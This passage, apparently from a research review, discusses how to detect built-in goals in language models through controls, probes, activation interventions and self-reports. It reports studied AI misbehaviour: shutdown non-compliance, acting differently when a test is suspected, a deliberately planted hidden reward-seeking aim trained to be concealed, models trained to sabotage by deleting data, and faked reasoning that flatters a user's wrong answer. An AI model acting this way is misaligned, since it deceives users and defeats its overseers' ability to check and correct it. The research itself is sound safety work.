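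In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. With more kinds of puzzle, the model gets less practice at the tricks specific to each kind, while working out what the grader will reward helps on all of them.

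If this is right, the best candidate for a built-in goal comes from training models to do whatever many different prompts ask. That would explain why the goal is so hard to see, since in most sessions pleasing an imagined grader and doing what the user asked require the same output.

### Controls

The most informative experiments changed one feature of the situation and kept the rest the same. Suppose again that a travel assistant recommends one airline more often than its prices justify. The bias might come from a hint in the prompt, a habit or a built-in goal, and each explanation predicts different results.

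| Change | Hint in the prompt | Habit | Built-in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anything that could suggest the airline | Bias disappears | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Reword the request but keep its meaning | Bias depends on whether the hint survives | Bias may come and go | Bias stays about the same |
| Tell the assistant to favour another airline | It switches | It may slip back | It may switch, or comply only in part |
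| Raise the airline's fares from £5 above the cheapest to £300 above | Depends on what the prompt says about price | Bias hardly changes | Bias shrinks as the sacrifice grows |

Rewording an instruction and clarifying it are different controls. Telling a model which of two instructions takes priority gives it new information, and an agent with a stable goal might well change its behavior in response.

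If the assistant obeys a conflicting instruction, that does not show it has no preference for the first airline, because the instruction may only be masking the preference. Researchers would learn more by varying the strength of the instruction, or how much the assistant must give up to follow it, than by testing a single command.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these controls depend on the model taking the situation at face value. In the Google DeepMind test, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply. In the version that warned it in advance, the figure was 89 per cent of such runs. A model that treats the shutdown as part of the puzzle may fail to comply because it is trying to solve the puzzle.

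A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also hide its goal. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflict between users and graders directly in the prompt, one model concluded that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 similarly treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the way the users wanted. An observer who saw only the code would have thought both models were loyal to the user.

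Realistic tests make it easier to tell whether a goal came from the model or the prompt. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends giving the model an ordinary task, such as drafting an email to an investor, with nothing in the files to suggest what it should do about any wrongdoing it finds. By contrast, one test the paper criticises left the model a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself, telling it to leave the note out of its report to avoid retraining. The paper warns that when a model obeys such a note, nobody can tell whether it wanted to avoid retraining or just followed the suggestion.

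Asking a model questions or reading its reasoning can miss some of what it is thinking about. Anthropic trained a monitor to read the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. Højmark and colleagues report that the monitor detected signs of the model thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

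## Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic's monitor could detect what the text left out because it read the model's activations. If a built-in goal is a state inside the model, as representationalists think, researchers should be able to find it there too. Between prompts, the goal would be a structure in the weights. Given some prompts, that structure would produce a pattern of activations that pushes the output towards the goal. Researchers mostly look for these patterns of activations because raw weights are very hard to read.

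### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact from the activations at one layer of a network, often by calculating

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers the probe learns from examples, and *g* turns the result into a label. A probe for truth might learn from 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, after which researchers would try it on new ones.

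An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the information may be left over from earlier processing and that later steps may never use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, noted that early work had largely assumed that models use the information probes find. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the right answer 74 per cent of the time on trials in which the model gave a wrong one.

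A powerful probe may also solve the problem itself instead of reading the solution from the model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check in which researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task and see how much worse it does. If it does about as well on both tasks, its success on the real one is weak evidence that the model contains the solution.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens to the output. They can delete part of an activation pattern, add to it (steering), or copy in activations from a different run (patching). *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) combined deletion with a probe for truth. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's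 activations into thousands of simpler parts, called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them.

Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high on both changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and deleting random ones changed 1 per cent. In a test on 800 statements, deleting the features that affected the answers changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. The model answered "false" more often but was no more honest, so these features didn't simply turn lying on or off.

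Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found that replacing some activations changed the count, even though probes could recover little from them. If a probe finds no sign of a goal, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used behavioural tests, probes and some patching to study one agent. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a map drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 × 7 squares to 15 × 15, and from open floors to mazes. The agent made the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest maps and 79 per cent of the time on the largest.

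The researchers then reflected the maps, rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes didn't make the maps harder, and none made a significant difference, so the agent wasn't succeeding through a habit such as heading for the bottom right-hand corner.

Other maps contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. On a map with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent on the same map without a key.

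The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, the weights pulled the agent away from the task in the prompt, as a built-in goal would. But the system prompt explained what keys were for, which may have hinted that they were worth having. The agent could also be drawn to keys without having the goal of collecting them. One could test for that goal by blocking the direct path to a key and seeing whether the agent goes around.

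An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, may be bad at planning, or may be mistaken about where things are. The wrong turn looks the same in each case, which is one reason the researchers think we can't determine an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. They looked for the agent's internal representation of the map by training probes on its activations from just before and just after it reasoned.

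Before the agent reasoned, the better of two kinds of probe correctly identified the contents of a square about 70 per cent of the time. It was imprecise about walls but placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. If the probe's map had been the real one, 58 per cent of the agent's mistakes would have been among the best available moves, so many of them may have come from an inaccurate picture of the map rather than from the lack of a goal. But the probe's map was not exactly what the agent used, since the agent's moves as a whole scored slightly better when judged by the real map than by the probe's (about 87 per cent against 83).

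After the model reasoned, probe accuracy about the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a separate probe for upcoming moves went from 42 to 66 per cent accuracy on the next move. For sequences of five moves or more, the move probe did better before reasoning, when it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a route often goes straight for several squares. The model seems to have begun with a rough route, and by the end of its reasoning its activations were focused on the next step.

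The interventions were less successful. The researchers patched in activations from maps where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either where the prompt described the map or just before the output. Replacing everything the network has computed about a map is rather like showing it a different map, so the result doesn't show that the agent used the representation found with the probes to choose its moves. The prompt also supplied the goal, so even a perfect result would only have located that goal while it was active.

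### Planning ahead

There is better causal evidence that models can represent an outcome in advance and work towards it, although the outcomes are small. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. They traced which features had influenced which, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

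When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time, usually leading up to it sensibly. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some.

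In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found similar planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. Changing the activations at a single token near the end of the first line changed both the rhyme in the second line and the words before it. In another test, they removed the last word from a finished second line and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. The model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line were already leading up to it.

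A planned rhyme fits the definition of a goal fairly well, since the model reaches the same ending through different words in different poems. But the prompt asked for the rhyme, and the plan ends with the line. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) extends this idea to coding tasks with several steps. It identifies attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose output encodes the next step. Inserting this encoding elsewhere could make a model carry out the step in a different programming language, so the encoding seems to specify what to achieve rather than which tokens to write.

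A model can also work towards an outcome while its written reasoning suggests otherwise. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine unaided. It wrote what looked like a calculation, but its features showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which would make its answer match the user's.

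### A model with a hidden objective

To study an aim that no prompt supplies, researchers at Anthropic built one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained it on invented articles, memos and papers about reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The documents described 52 biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong.
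2. They rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases.
3. They checked whether it also exploited the other five, which they had never rewarded.

It did, much more often than before the second step. It also sometimes exploited a new reward-model bias that it had just read about in a news article, even when the user's question was about something else. It was less likely to do this when the article described the biases of mathematicians or academic reviewers. An aim of pleasing reward models explains these results, which a collection of 47 habits wouldn't. The aim also meets the criterion for a built-in goal, because a request for a recipe doesn't imply it and pursuing it makes the recipe worse.

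The researchers also trained the model to conceal this aim, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, one of them after a single researcher spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. It failed after its members had worked more than 70 hours in total, and identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. The result is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside models than it seems, because the researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data could have led a team to the same documents.

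Lindsey and colleagues then examined the circuits of this model. One feature represented the reward models' biases, and in ordinary text it was active almost only where the text mentioned those biases. Yet it was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, whatever the topic. When they kept the same questions but removed the dialogue format, it was active in only one. Training had apparently tied the aim to the Assistant character. This agrees with Marks and colleagues' finding that the model revealed its secret more often when writing the user's lines, or narrating, than when writing the Assistant's.

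The feature was always active in dialogue, but it affected the output only when there was a bias to exploit. After writing a poem, for example, the model often added a verse about the poem itself, because it had learned from text that reward models scored such verses highly. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this from 48 to 12 per cent. After listing law schools, the model advised the user to call the emergency services in 42 per cent of runs and to vote in 56 per cent. Suppressing the features cut these figures to 6 per cent and zero.

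By contrast, when a user asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the bias features had only a weak influence on the model's recommendation of chocolate. The recommendation came mostly from a direct link between recipes and chocolate, which training had rewarded many times. So the same model had both an aim and a habit, and someone who saw only its answer couldn't have told which was responsible.

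Other models trained to have a particular aim show it only in certain settings. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work by deleting data or breaking code, and they generally behaved normally for anyone else. Such a model could answer thousands of ordinary prompts without showing what it would do inside Anthropic.

These experiments show that weights can store an aim that no prompt mentions, and that a model can have an aim without acting on it. They don't show that ordinary models have such aims, because the researchers put these in deliberately. The training documents also described the biases explicitly, which probably made the aim easier to find. A goal that arose by accident might not be described anywhere in the training data.

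### Asking the model

Models can sometimes report their built-in goals, which makes those goals much easier to find. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to make risky choices without telling it that it did so. When they asked how it decided between lotteries, it described itself as risk-seeking. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to weigh the features of its options by randomly chosen amounts. It could then report those amounts fairly accurately without seeing any of its own choices.

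The mechanism may be simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to a model's weights is enough to produce this kind of self-description, and that adding one fixed pattern to the activations can reproduce the whole effect on behaviour. It also reports that each pattern was specific to one subject, so these patterns are not evidence of a general ability to introspect.

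Models are often wrong about themselves. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Internally, it had estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) says that models' reports of their learned behaviour are unreliable without training, and proposes training them to report it better.

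*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models described how they would act consistently, but that these descriptions predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as their own. A model that says it would never deceive a user may just be describing how AI assistants usually behave. The risk-seeking model's answer is better evidence because it is unusual. It would be better still if a copy trained to avoid risk gave the opposite answer to the same question, since a generic description couldn't account for both.

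### Directions for character traits

Researchers can also look for a model's character in its activations. To find a pattern for evil, they have a model write as someone who wants to hurt people and then as someone harmless. They subtract the average activations during the harmless writing from the average during the malicious writing. Adding the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation makes its replies more malicious.

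Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such patterns in copies of OLMo 3, an open model, saved at different points in its training. Patterns for some traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, and patterns from early copies could still steer the finished assistant. So a model has a pattern for evil long before anyone trains it to be an assistant. It needs something of the kind to write villains, so finding the pattern doesn't show that the model is malicious.

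Of these patterns, the one a model uses by default is better evidence of its tendencies. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant character to one direction in the activations of several open models, and finds that some prompts and some kinds of long conversation can push a model away from it. The default character is therefore a real but fairly fragile tendency.

A pattern for preference is closer to a goal than a pattern for humour or rudeness. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose when playing the Assistant. The probe also helped predict the choices of other characters, and steering with it changed what every character chose. Perhaps a model's characters share some machinery for preferring one thing to another but have different likes and dislikes. The sharing has limits, though.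 *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait, such as assertiveness, looks different in a model's activations depending on which character it plays, so a probe that works well on the Assistant may miss the same trait in a villain.

### What would count against a built-in goal

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that praising users' work and agreeing with their mistakes correspond to separate internal patterns in several models. They could strengthen or weaken either behaviour without affecting the other. This counts against inferring from the two behaviours that a model has a built-in goal of pleasing users, because if a single goal were behind both, we would expect them to have some internal state in common.

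It isn't conclusive, because the shared state might come earlier in the network. The model with the hidden objective used different features to add a verse to a poem and to recommend voting, but the bias features fed into both. The observer could still defend the hypothesis by finding a similar state that precedes both praise and agreement. If nobody could find one after a thorough search, it would be more reasonable to say that the model has two habits.

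An intervention can provide more direct evidence against a goal. If researchers suppress the state they think is the goal and the model's behaviour doesn't change, they have probably picked the wrong state. But habit might sustain some of the behaviour, as it did with the chocolate. To allow for this, researchers could tell the model about a new bias after suppressing the state. A model with only its habits left would keep recommending chocolate but ignore the new bias.

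Finding no candidate is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Suppose a search detected a built-in goal in one out of four models that had one, and never gave a false positive. An observer who thought a goal 10 per cent likely should lower that estimate only to about 8 per cent if the search found nothing. If the search detected nine out of ten, the estimate should fall to about 1 per cent. Researchers can measure detection rates on models with deliberately planted behaviours, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have released 56 such models for this purpose. However, a method that finds planted behaviours may do worse on a goal that nobody planted.
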